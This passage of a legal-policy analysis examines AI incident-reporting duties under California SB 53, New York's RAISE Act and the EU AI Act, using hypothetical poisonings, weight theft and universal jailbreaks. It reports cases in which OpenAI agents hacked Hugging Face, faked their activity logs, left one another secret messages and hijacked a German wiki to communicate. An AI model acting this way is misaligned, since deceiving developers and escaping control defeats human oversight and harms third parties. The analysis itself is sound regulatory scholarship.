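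The deception provision was the most plausible basis for requiring OpenAI to report. Arnold and Llerena examined it in July and found each element uncertain. They could not tell from public accounts whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the evaluation exception arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. Their reading is more accurate than KQED's statement that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. They thought a materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest element to show, because the financial damage was limited and no one was physically injured.

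Stronger evidence of deception emerged after Snow's brief answer on 10 August. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes an independent report from late August, which found that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 700 agents had joined the attack. Faking logs inside OpenAI's own systems looks much more like deceiving the developer than breaking out of a test does. The agents' conduct would still have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, but Snow's answer should not be treated as final on this criterion.

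Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, also appears to have thought that the hack fell outside SB 53. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. By September he was more critical, telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it gave the state several ways to act, and that people who had dismissed such risks as science fiction had been wrong. He criticized the compromise law as too weak but did not accuse Cal OES of misreading it.

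Governor Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Snow had told legislators that Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has since called for a stronger SB 53.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). This is consistent with Cal OES's conclusion, because a company could foresee a hack without foreseeing $1 billion in damage from it.

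### Three cases of chemical or biological harm

The table applies both readings to three invented cases. In each, the attackers used ordinary accounts, and a frontier model gave them expert-level help that went beyond public information.

| Case | Large-harm reading | Large-risk reading |
|---|---|---|
| One person poisoned | No report | Report only if the event could have passed the threshold |
| 60 people seriously injured in one attack | Report | Report |
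| 12 unconnected poisonings, each seriously injuring five people | No report | Report only a poisoning that could have passed the threshold by itself |

One poisoned person is far below the threshold, and most attempts to kill a particular victim never endanger 50 others. The developer would therefore probably not have to report the alleged Charlotte plot in either state, even if every allegation against ChatGPT were true. It could also argue that the chatbot's help was not expert-level, or that a poison meant for one man was not a weapon. The large-risk reading would matter if only one person fell ill but the poisoner had made enough of an agent to harm a crowd and had begun to release it. In the EU, by contrast, a single death can be enough to require a report.

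Sixty serious injuries from one attack would be enough on the large-harm reading, which requires at least 51. The developer's lawyers would then dispute the model's role, arguing that the attacker already had the necessary skill or that the model's answers only repeated published work. They would also examine the medical records closely, because if ten of the injuries turned out to be minor, the remaining 50 would be too few.

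The 12 small poisonings also injure 60 people, but the users do not know one another, so there is no single incident. The definition refers to harm from a single incident in which a model assists with a weapon, and here the model assisted each user separately. That would still be true if all 12 had exploited the same flaw in the model, which would be the strongest argument for treating the poisonings as one incident. The argument would be better if one user had made the poison and supplied the others.

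A developer that noticed the pattern would have information useful to the authorities and to its competitors, but would probably have no duty to report it as a critical safety incident. The quarterly summaries that large developers send to the states would not include it either, because they cover only risks from the developers' internal use of their models.

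## What counts as a reportable event in the European Union

In the European Union, each of those 12 poisonings could require its own report, because the AI Act sets no minimum number of victims. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

1. a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
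2. serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
3. a breach of obligations under EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights
4. serious harm to property or the environment

A chemical or biological attack will usually qualify because it harms people. One death or serious harm to one person's health is enough, but the harm must occur. If the intended victim never drinks the poison, the event is at most a near miss, which the definition does not cover.

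The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The fullest official explanation is in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which concerns the separate duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems. Under the draft, harm to health can be serious if it threatens life, impairs a bodily function even temporarily, or requires a hospital stay. One hospital stay would be enough under this standard, while even hundreds might not be enough under the California and New York laws.

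Some attacks would qualify without hurting anyone. Contaminating a city's waterworks could count as disruption of critical infrastructure, since the draft lists contamination of water, soil or air among the signs that a disruption is irreversible. That is a broad use of "irreversible", because engineers can clean up many contaminants. For property, the draft's test is whether the damage leaves the thing unfit for its purpose, with a suggested threshold of more than 5% of the purchase price. A contaminated restaurant kitchen might meet that test, although the damage would be far below the states' $1 billion threshold. A poisoned river could also qualify, because the draft's criteria for environmental harm, taken from existing EU law, include the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage.

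The fundamental rights part of the definition makes few additional cases of chemical or biological misuse reportable. The European Commission's draft limits this part to large-scale interference with rights in the EU's Charter, and its examples all involve discrimination, such as recruitment software that rejects candidates because of their ethnicity. Poisoning someone is a crime under national law rather than this kind of interference.

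A single poisoning can probably be a reportable event. Article 55 requires reports of "serious incidents" without adding that they must be systemic, and Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice sets a deadline specifically for "a death of a person". The Code also allows less detailed reports for smaller cases. A provider might still object that one poisoning is too small for rules about systemic risk, which the Act defines partly by its significant impact on the EU market. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that contains Commitment 9, gives this objection some support, because signatories agree to interpret their commitments in light of systemic risk.

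### Why the draft guidance is only an analogy

The Commission wrote its draft for Article 73 and expressly excluded Article 55, as the law firm Freshfields also emphasised. Both duties use the definition in Article 3(49), so a court would need a good reason to interpret it differently for each. But providers of high-risk systems sell products with a stated purpose, such as reading medical scans or sorting job applications, while a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The parts of the draft that depend on a stated purpose are therefore a poor guide to Article 55.

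The guidance also still appears to be a draft. The Commission took comments until 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the consultation page, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), still offered only the draft. The Digital Omnibus has since made the guidance much less urgent by postponing the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

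The AI Office does not appear to have issued guidance on how Article 3(49) applies to models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the Commission published a template for Article 55 reports on 4 November 2025, with fields that match the information required by the Code. The template helps a provider describe an incident, but is less useful for deciding whether one has happened.

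### A definition about systems and a duty for model providers

Article 3(49) refers to an AI system, whereas Article 55 applies to the provider of a model. Under the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on OpenAI's GPT models.

A company that supplied only a model could therefore argue that it had no AI system and so nothing to report. Accepting that argument would defeat the purpose of Article 55(1)(c), which applies only to model providers. The argument also conflicts with Recital 115 in the preamble to the EU AI Act, under which the duty arises if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Recitals are not binding, but EU courts use them to interpret the articles.

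The better reading is that an AI system must be involved but can belong to anyone, as long as it includes the provider's model. Misuse will almost always meet that condition, because even someone who downloads a model's weights needs software to run them, and the two together form a system. If a customer used another company's AI laboratory assistant to make a toxin and someone died, the provider of the underlying model would have to report the death.

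The Code takes the same approach. Under Commitment 9, a signatory must report when "the involvement of their model" leads to one of the listed harms. But if a court rejected this reading of the Act, the Code could not preserve it, because the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions.

A model provider may not know about an incident in another company's product. Under the European Commission's chapter, signatories must therefore check police reports, news stories and social media for signs of incidents. They must also tell users and the businesses that build on their models how to report incidents.

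### When the model worked as designed

Suppose a user tricks a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards and poisons someone using its advice. Under the European Commission's draft, a malfunction includes any function that does not perform as intended. The safeguards were meant to stop this user and did not, so the chatbot malfunctioned.

Now suppose the user poses as a student and asks ordinary questions about toxicology, which the model answers accurately, as its developer intended. Nothing has malfunctioned, so the provider has to report the poisoning only if it counts as an "incident", which the Act does not define. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and its examples, such as misclassification, lost accuracy and downtime, are all product failures. But the draft also cites the OECD, which defines an AI incident as an event in which the development or use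 of AI results in actual harm. That definition would include the poisoning.

| How the attacker got help | If an incident must be a product failure | If harmful use is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards | Covered | Covered |
| Asked innocent-looking questions and got accurate answers | Not covered | Covered |
| Removed the safeguards from an open-weight copy | Probably not covered | Covered |
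| Used a model that never had safeguards | Not covered | Covered |

The broader definition is more convincing. If only product failures counted, a provider would have to report when its safeguards failed, but a provider that had never built any would have nothing to report. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted that result. The Act also refers to an "incident or malfunctioning", which suggests that an incident can be something other than a malfunction. However, the Commission's draft warns against drawing a strict distinction between the two words, which weakens this textual argument.

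Recital 115 also supports the broader definition, since it refers to "use of the model" without requiring a fault. The Code supports it too. Its list of systemic risks begins with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and includes lowering the barriers for "malicious actors", which a model does most when it works well.

### How far "indirectly" reaches

Harm from a chatbot's advice depends on what a person does with it. The European Commission's draft treats an incident as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Lawyers call this a but-for test. An incident can still be an indirect cause when a person's decision comes between it and the harm. In one of the draft's examples, a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor relies on the result, which harms the patient.

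But the doctor was trying to help, whereas a poisoner means to kill, and in many legal systems a deliberate crime by someone else can break the chain of causation. A common exception covers people whose job was to prevent that crime, such as a security guard who leaves a warehouse unlocked before a burglary. Providers of systemic-risk models are in a similar position, because Article 55 also requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which include help for chemical and biological attackers. An attacker's decision should therefore not release them from the duty to report.

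The but-for test needs some limit, because it would otherwise cover help that nobody would want reported. If a poisoner asked a chatbot for a bus timetable and would have missed the victim without it, the death would not have occurred as it did without the chatbot.

The draft limits causation to a system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and excludes harm from "wrong, unexpected use". This works well for software that reads scans, but it excludes very little for a general-purpose model, because providers already know that some users will ask about poisons. It doesn't even clearly exclude the bus timetable, since looking up a bus is an intended use of a chatbot.

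A more useful limit would depend on what the model contributed. Courts in negligence cases often ask whether the harm came from the danger that made the conduct careless. Under a similar test, the provider would report if the model had helped the attacker choose, make, obtain or deliver the agent, but not if it had helped only with travel or spelling. Neither the Act nor the Code contains this test, but it would prevent "indirectly" from being read too broadly without excusing every provider whose user had a criminal purpose.

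Under Commitment 9, signatories need only "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model led to the harm. They do not have to prove causation before they report. A provider that found a detailed conversation about the poison in the suspect's account would generally have grounds for that suspicion, even if it could not tell how closely the suspect had followed the advice.

### Help that any library could have given

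Unlike the California and New York laws, Article 3(49) has no exclusion for publicly available information. A poisoner might ask a chatbot about a common garden plant, get only what a library's toxicology handbook contains, and kill one person. In California and New York, the exclusion would prevent this from being a catastrophic risk, even if the poisoner had killed many more people.

The provider would instead have to dispute causation by arguing that the killer could have read the handbook. That argument is weak if "concrete form" includes details such as the time and place of the death, because going to a library for the handbook would probably have changed them. It is stronger if the question is whether the victim would probably have died anyway. The answer would then depend on evidence that the police are more likely to have than the provider, such as whether the killer had picked the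 plant before opening the chatbot.

If the killer relied on the chatbot's answer, it is safer for the provider to report the death. The provider can explain in the report that the information was public, and the AI Office can give the case low priority.

The drawback is that the AI Office could receive reports of many ordinary murders that reveal nothing new about AI, because people use chatbots for much of what they once looked up elsewhere. The provider of a conventional search engine that led the killer to the same handbook would have no such duty under Article 55. Bommasani and colleagues warned that broad criteria can make the important reports hard to find, and the European Commission raised a similar concern in its draft when it argued for a narrow reading of the fundamental-rights provision. An exclusion like the one in the state laws would reduce the number of reports, but the EU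 would then face the same difficult question as the states about models that gather and explain published work.

### An attack outside the Union

Suppose someone in Brazil kills a neighbour with help from a chatbot whose underlying model is also sold in France. The AI Act applies to the model's provider because it has placed the model on the EU market, but it is less certain that the provider must report a death in Brazil.

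Article 3(49) does not specify where the harm must occur. Only the part on fundamental rights mentions EU law, and a death in any country can qualify. Article 73, on high-risk systems, requires providers to report to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred, which implies an incident inside the Union. Article 55 has no equivalent wording. It requires providers to report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities.

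Including foreign attacks also makes practical sense. If the model gave dangerous help in Brazil, it could probably give the same help in France, and the AI Office would want to know before someone there asked for it.

A provider that learns of such a death should assume that it has to report, because the Act does not limit Article 55 to incidents in the Union. The provider could reasonably object that the Act protects people in the Union, that systemic risk depends on a significant impact on the EU market, and that monitoring police reports worldwide would be a heavy burden, but these objections would be more persuasive if Article 55 had such a limit. Its argument would be stronger if the killer had used a version unavailable in Europe, although the Commission might treat that version as the same model.

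The same reasoning applies to the alleged plot in Charlotte. If the poisoning had seriously harmed the man and ChatGPT had helped cause that harm, OpenAI might have had to report a crime in North Carolina to the AI Office.

### What OpenAI has chosen to report

The best-known examples of companies applying the definition involve AI agents that escaped their developers' control, and they suggest different readings of it. As well as the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI reported an incident in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message one another. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed on 7 September 2026 that the Commission had received a report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* and The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Euractiv wrote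 eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident, but Regnier's on-the-record confirmation is better evidence.

OpenAI's decision to report the wiki incident is surprising. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, the consultant Hennis (2026) compared the incident with the harms in Article 3(49) and found that it did not obviously fit any of them. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and a disused wiki full of agents' messages was unlikely to count as serious harm to property. Hennis suggested that OpenAI may have wanted to avoid relying on a narrow definition just after admitting that it needed to disclose more.

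Yet OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, in which it says its agents did only harmless tasks and retrieved public information. Euractiv inferred that the company might be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. The report on the wiki makes that less likely, but it does not show that the Commission would have required that report, since Regnier did not say which provision the report came under.

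Lawyers disagree about whether even the Hugging Face incident was reportable. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the exemption for testing probably made it unreportable, but Herbosch and his co-author Hannes Bastians disagree. Their dispute would not affect a case in which a customer used a chatbot already on sale to poison someone. If the Commission opens formal proceedings this month, which Stanciuc describes as possible, its decisions could include the first official interpretation of what counts as a serious incident involving a model.

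### How the Code binds, and who has signed it

A provider that signs the Code agrees to follow Commitment 9, including its fixed deadlines. In return, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the provider follows the Code. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a signatory can withdraw at any time. The legal duty still comes from Article 55, so a signatory that ignored a fatal poisoning would risk a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Act.

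Providers that do not sign the Code must still report serious incidents "without undue delay", as the Act requires, and must show in some other way that they comply. The Commission expects them to describe the measures they have taken and explain why these are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code. They may also receive more requests for information. For incident reports, a provider would have to show that it can find out about a poisoning, decide whether its model was involved and alert the AI Office quickly. Adopting the Code's deadlines without signing it would probably be the easiest way to satisfy the Commission.

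In September 2026 the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 full signatories:

- **United States:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER
- **Elsewhere:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias

Commitment 9 applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the safety chapter and rejected those on transparency and copyright, but it has made the same incident-reporting commitments as the full signatories.

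Meta is the most prominent company to have refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews (2025) reported. He objected to the Code as a whole, not to incident reporting in particular. TechInformed noted soon after the Code's publication that no Chinese company had signed, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were still missing from the list of signatories in September 2026. If any of them places a systemic-risk model on the EU market, it will have the same duty as OpenAI to report a poisoning, but will have to persuade the AI Office that its own procedures are good enough.

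## Foiled plots, bypassed safeguards and thefts that hurt no one

A developer that discovers someone tried to make a biological weapon with its model may not have to report it, because all three laws mostly require reports only after harm has happened. The table shows the outcome for four hypothetical events in which all three laws cover the developer and nobody has died or fallen ill.

| Event | California and New York | European Union |
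|---|---|---|
| Developer bans a user who sought help with a weapon | No report | No report |
| Police arrest a plotter before an attack | No report | No report, unless making the agent caused serious harm |
| Outside tester finds a general way round biological safeguards | No report | No incident report, but signatories of the Code may have to review their safety measures |
| Thief copies the model weights but has not used them | No report | Signatories should report; doubtful for other providers |

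The provision on a model that deceives its developer is the only part of the state definitions that does not require harm. It covers none of the four events in the table, because people rather than models were responsible for them.

### The banned user and the foiled plot

A developer's monitoring might flag a user who has spent a week asking for help with a toxin. If staff read the conversations, decide that he is serious and close his account, neither California nor New York requires a report, because even under the large-risk reading, a critical safety incident must involve some harm. In the EU, the event is at most a near miss.

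The user may still be dangerous and can open an account with another company. The states' 24-hour emergency rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and a conversation that has harmed nobody is not normally one. None of the three reporting duties therefore obliges the developer to call the police.

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia over conversations about violence. It considered telling the police but decided that the conversations did not show a credible or imminent plan. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI later said that it would have alerted the police under its revised criteria. A developer that bans a user it suspects of planning a poisoning must also decide whether to tell the police, without being certain what the user intends.

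China's 2023 rules on generative AI, by contrast, require providers to report users' misuse to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices. But the rules mainly concern unlawful content and were not designed to catch people making weapons.

A foiled plot gives much better evidence of intent. Police might arrest a man who has made a small amount of a toxin and find months of chatbot conversations on his phone. The developer still has no duty to report in California or New York. It has none in the EU either, unless someone was seriously harmed. Harm to the plotter himself would probably count, because Article 3(49) refers to the health of "a person" and does not exclude the person who caused the harm. If he had poisoned himself while making the toxin and spent a night in hospital, the provider would probably have to report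 it. Whether the AI Office hears about the plot could therefore depend on whether he injured himself, which has little to do with how much the model helped him.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires providers that have signed it to include in any serious incident report the patterns from their monitoring that they can reasonably connect to the incident, such as data on near misses. If a poisoner killed someone after using a particular trick to get past a chatbot's safeguards, and 40 other users had tried the same trick without hurting anyone, the provider would have to tell the AI Office about the 40. If the poisoner had not hurt anyone either, the provider would not have to file an incident report about any of them.

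### A bypass that an outside tester finds

Security researchers use the term "universal jailbreak" for a technique that defeats a model's safeguards for almost any dangerous question. A tester who finds one, tells the developer and harms nobody has not caused a critical safety incident, because the tester did not access the weights and tricking a model does not count as the model deceiving its developer.

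This may be the most useful of the four events to know about for public safety, because until the developer fixes the flaw, anyone who learns the technique effectively has a model without safeguards.

The tester's discovery may not even be a near miss, because a tester who never meant to make anything was not close to causing a serious incident. The argument that it was a near miss would be stronger if the developer's logs showed that strangers had been using the technique. A bypass also does not fit the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. The list in that category is open-ended, but its examples are cyberattacks and the theft of weights, which are different kinds of failure from a chatbot being persuaded to answer a question.

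The AI Office could still learn of the discovery more slowly, through an update to the signatory's Safety and Security Framework, the document describing how it assesses and limits systemic risks. A signatory must review its framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include near misses that suggest an unacceptable risk, and safety measures that have become materially less effective. A general bypass of biological safeguards could well meet the second description. If the signatory then changes its framework, it must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it, along with a changelog explaining the reasons. This rule doesn't require it to send anything if it patches the flaw without changing the framework.

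*Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) describes tests by investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok did not stop the investigators from developing detailed attack plans. The government knew the results because the testers worked for a public body. If a private firm had run the same tests, the state definitions would not have required any of the four developers to report the results.

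### Weights that a thief has not yet used

A thief who copies a model's weights can remove the safeguards and run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see the conversations. In California and New York, the developer does not have to report the theft until it results in death or bodily injury, and the developer might not know when that happens. It would probably learn of a poisoning only if police traced the advice to the stolen copy. By then the thief could have passed the weights to other people, and the developer could not recall them with a software update.

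In the EU, whether an incident that hurts no one must be reported depends on a mismatch between the Code and the Act. Commitment 9 of the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and gives the exfiltration of model weights as an example. The glossary defines exfiltration as access to the weights, or their transfer out of secure storage, by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. Neither passage mentions injury, so read alone, they make a harmless theft reportable.

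But Commitment 9 covers serious incidents, and under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition of that term takes priority. That definition, in Article 3(49), has no category for cybersecurity breaches. On a strict reading, the provider would have to report the theft only if it also led to one of the four harms listed there. The most likely of these is serious harm to property. The AI Office could argue that weights are valuable largely because they are secret, so losing that secrecy is a serious harm. The provider could reply that its own copy works exactly as before. The provider's argument is better under the Commission's draft test, which is whether the damage leaves property unfit for its purpose.

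The strict reading also has a weakness, because it would mean the five-day deadline rarely applied. The experts who drafted the Code evidently expected providers to report breaches whether or not they led to further harm. The Commission also considers cybersecurity breaches to be serious incidents, although Fischer and Presta point out that its guidance is not binding.

A provider that has signed the Code should therefore report a theft of weights even if no harm has followed. The Commission judges signatories by whether they follow the Code, and one that stayed silent would be using a technical argument about definitions to escape its own written commitment. Meta and other providers that have not signed could make that argument more freely, and they would probably be right on the wording of the Act alone.

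### The broader definitions that legislators dropped

California's legislature once approved a definition that would have covered the theft. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required developers to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general. The key phrase defined this as "an incident that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by one of four means:

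1. A model acts on its own, other than at a user's request.
2. Someone steals, misuses or gains unauthorised access to the model weights, or the weights escape or get out by accident.
3. Technical or administrative controls fail critically.
4. Someone uses the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

For chemical and biological misuse, a critical harm meant the creation or use of a weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties". But an incident only had to increase the risk of that harm to be reportable. The theft of a model's weights would have qualified if the model was capable enough to make a mass-casualty attack more likely. A general bypass of biological safeguards could have qualified as a critical failure of technical controls.

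The foiled plot is harder to classify. A plot to release a biological agent in a railway station, planned with substantial help from a model, would probably have come under the fourth category, but a plot to poison a business partner would not, because one death is not mass casualties. The banned user would have qualified only if the model had given him real help, since asking for a weapon and being refused does not demonstrably increase any risk.

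The word "demonstrably" would also have caused arguments. A developer might have said that a bypass proved only that its model could give dangerous answers, not that those answers would help a novice. But that argument would have been about the danger the model posed, whereas under SB 53 the developer can settle the question by pointing out that nobody has been harmed.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, resembled SB 1047. It covered thefts of model weights, control failures and similar events if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. According to BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025), the bill placed duties on large developers and defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The March 2026 amendment replaced these definitions with California's.

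The amendment broadened the law by lowering the casualty threshold to more than 50 and extending the reporting duty to smaller frontier developers. But it also removed the increased-risk test, which matters more for the events in the table than either of those changes, because developers will have fewer events to report without it.

California's law may be narrower because of the advice of the governor's working group. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened SB 53. Both explanations are plausible, and they are compatible, since a company that wanted fewer duties could cite the working group's advice.

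### Other ways the information can reach officials

Large frontier developers must send Cal OES and its New York counterpart summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These are the only regular compulsory reports on risks that have not yet caused harm. A summary might cover whether the company's own staff could misuse a model that does not yet have safeguards, or whether the model could evade the company's controls. This gives officials useful early warning, because companies often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them. But the summaries don't cover a banned customer, a plotter with an ordinary account or an outside thief, because none of these involves internal use. A bypass might appear in a summary if the company relied on the same safeguards to control what its staff could do. Officials also receive only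 a summary, and only of the assessments that the company made.

Large developers must also publish safety frameworks and reports on the models they release. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 sets no standard for these documents and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Officials can learn from a framework how a company tests its biological safeguards, but the company need not disclose in it that those safeguards recently failed. However, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knew of a general bypass and kept assuring the public that its safeguards worked could break that rule.

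The voluntary channels in SB 53 offer limited help. Reports on smaller models must meet the same definition of a critical safety incident, so a harmless theft of such a model's weights would not count. A tester could try to report a bypass as a member of the public, but Cal OES is only required to review reports from developers and may leave public ones unread.

SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone has been injured. An engineer who thought that managers were hiding a theft of model weights could therefore report it even though the company had no duty to do so.

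AI companies also share some of this information with each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, including chemical and biological ones. This would include a general bypass. The Future of Life Institute found that details of how the companies use the agreement were unclear, and its description of the agreement does not mention telling a regulator.

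Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports about misuse they have detected and stopped. These can contain more detail than a government form would require, but the companies choose which cases to include. Google DeepMind says it aims to share information with governments if one of its models reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. That could apply to a serious bypass of safeguards, but the company could abandon this aim more easily than a legal duty.

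The federal government may also create a reporting channel. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting "breaches, hacks, and other incidents". That description would easily cover stolen weights but might not cover a user being banned.

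### Whether the laws should cover near misses

Aviation is the best-known precedent for collecting reports of near misses. Pilots and other aviation workers in the United States have sent confidential reports of near misses to NASA since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so investigators can find a dangerous pattern before it causes a crash.

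GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends something similar for AI. Kara would make near-miss reporting compulsory and test "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early, candid reports. He would also specify which data developers must preserve and require independent investigations of near misses that are serious enough. He points out that existing reporting duties did not reliably bring recent incidents to light. The public learned of them through independent research, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents had hacked and the AI firms' own disclosures.

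His examples are AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, and those companies may notice and complain. The theft of a model's weights or an unpublished bypass of its safeguards may have no outside witness, so the case for compulsory reports is stronger for these events than for his examples.

The main objection is that developers would have to report far more people than the hundreds of users in the Wall Street Journal's investigation, because many dangerous users ask questions that look harmless. In February 2026, for example, police in Seoul accused a 21-year-old woman of murdering two men with drugged drinks. An earlier victim had survived. Police said she had repeatedly asked ChatGPT about the danger of combining drugs with alcohol, and they cited the questions as evidence that she knew the drinks could kill.

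Patients, nurses and worried parents ask the same questions as the Seoul suspect every day, so a rule broad enough to catch the suspect before the deaths would also have sent regulators an enormous number of reports about innocent people, along with their private conversations. A conversation containing step-by-step poisoning details, as alleged in the Charlotte lawsuit, would be much easier to recognise as dangerous, but few users planning a poisoning name their intended victim.

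Broader reporting duties could also discourage companies from looking for misuse. A developer that reads few conversations would find few plots to report, and might seem safer than a competitor with better monitoring. Protecting companies from penalties would only partly solve this problem, because they may fear bad publicity or a lawsuit more than a fine. Regulators would probably also have to require a minimum level of monitoring.

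Reports can themselves create risk. A full account of a working bypass would be useful to an attacker, and every agency that stored a copy would be another place to steal it from. This is a good reason to limit what a report contains, but a weak reason to have no report. A report can omit the exact words the tester typed, because officials mostly need to know which safeguards failed, for how long, and whether other developers should check their models.

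These objections do not apply equally to the four events. Theft of weights is the easiest to add to the laws. It should be rare, its meaning is fairly clear, and a report on it need not contain anything that would help someone make a weapon. General bypasses are a reasonable second choice, but legislators would have to decide how general and how dangerous a bypass must be to require a report, since testers find minor ones all the time. Foiled plots would produce few reports if the duty began only when police told the developer about an arrest. Regulators would learn more from a periodic count of banned users, with a description of new patterns, than from thousands of separate files, and the developer could refer to police only the people who seemed likely to act.

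Regulators might also need more than one reporting system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that existing proposals had different, sometimes conflicting, designs and goals. A system for punishing companies works best with precise definitions and firm deadlines, but learning from near misses depends on people volunteering embarrassing information, which they are less likely to do if the same office can fine them.

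Requiring developers to report misuse will reveal little about open-weight models, because developers cannot see what people do with their copies. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) responded to New York's law by calling for independent incident reporting on open models and AI agents. They cited University of Toronto researchers who had shown that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Information about a chemical or biological plot involving an open-weight model would have to come from police, laboratories or suppliers.

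### California's move towards wider reporting

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, a month after its models hacked Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defined those incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover another Hugging Face hack but none of the four events in the table, not even the theft of OpenAI's own weights by an outsider.

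Governor Newsom went further in September, ordering state agencies to draft new safety rules. According to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026), the order revived parts of SB 1047, including the "kill switch" for shutting down dangerous models. The state then consulted outside experts on how to update its laws.

Before that work was complete, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) on 10 November. The paper described SB 53 as a way of producing evidence about AI risks to inform later laws. It concluded that California would need to ensure that the government received sufficient information about serious incidents, and it listed the sorting of incident information among the choices that would shape the law for years. This position is more cautious than Kara's call for compulsory near-miss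 reports, but it exposes a problem with the present definition, because a law meant to produce evidence will produce little if hardly any event meets its threshold.

The state published its recommendations on 18 November. One was to "expand safety incident reporting", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They also included independent testing throughout a model's development and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The governor's office did not define the expansion in its summary, but it cited dozens of incidents in which models had escaped from tests, so officials may have been thinking more of escapes than of foiled poisonings.

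Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation and said the experts had given him a starting point, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

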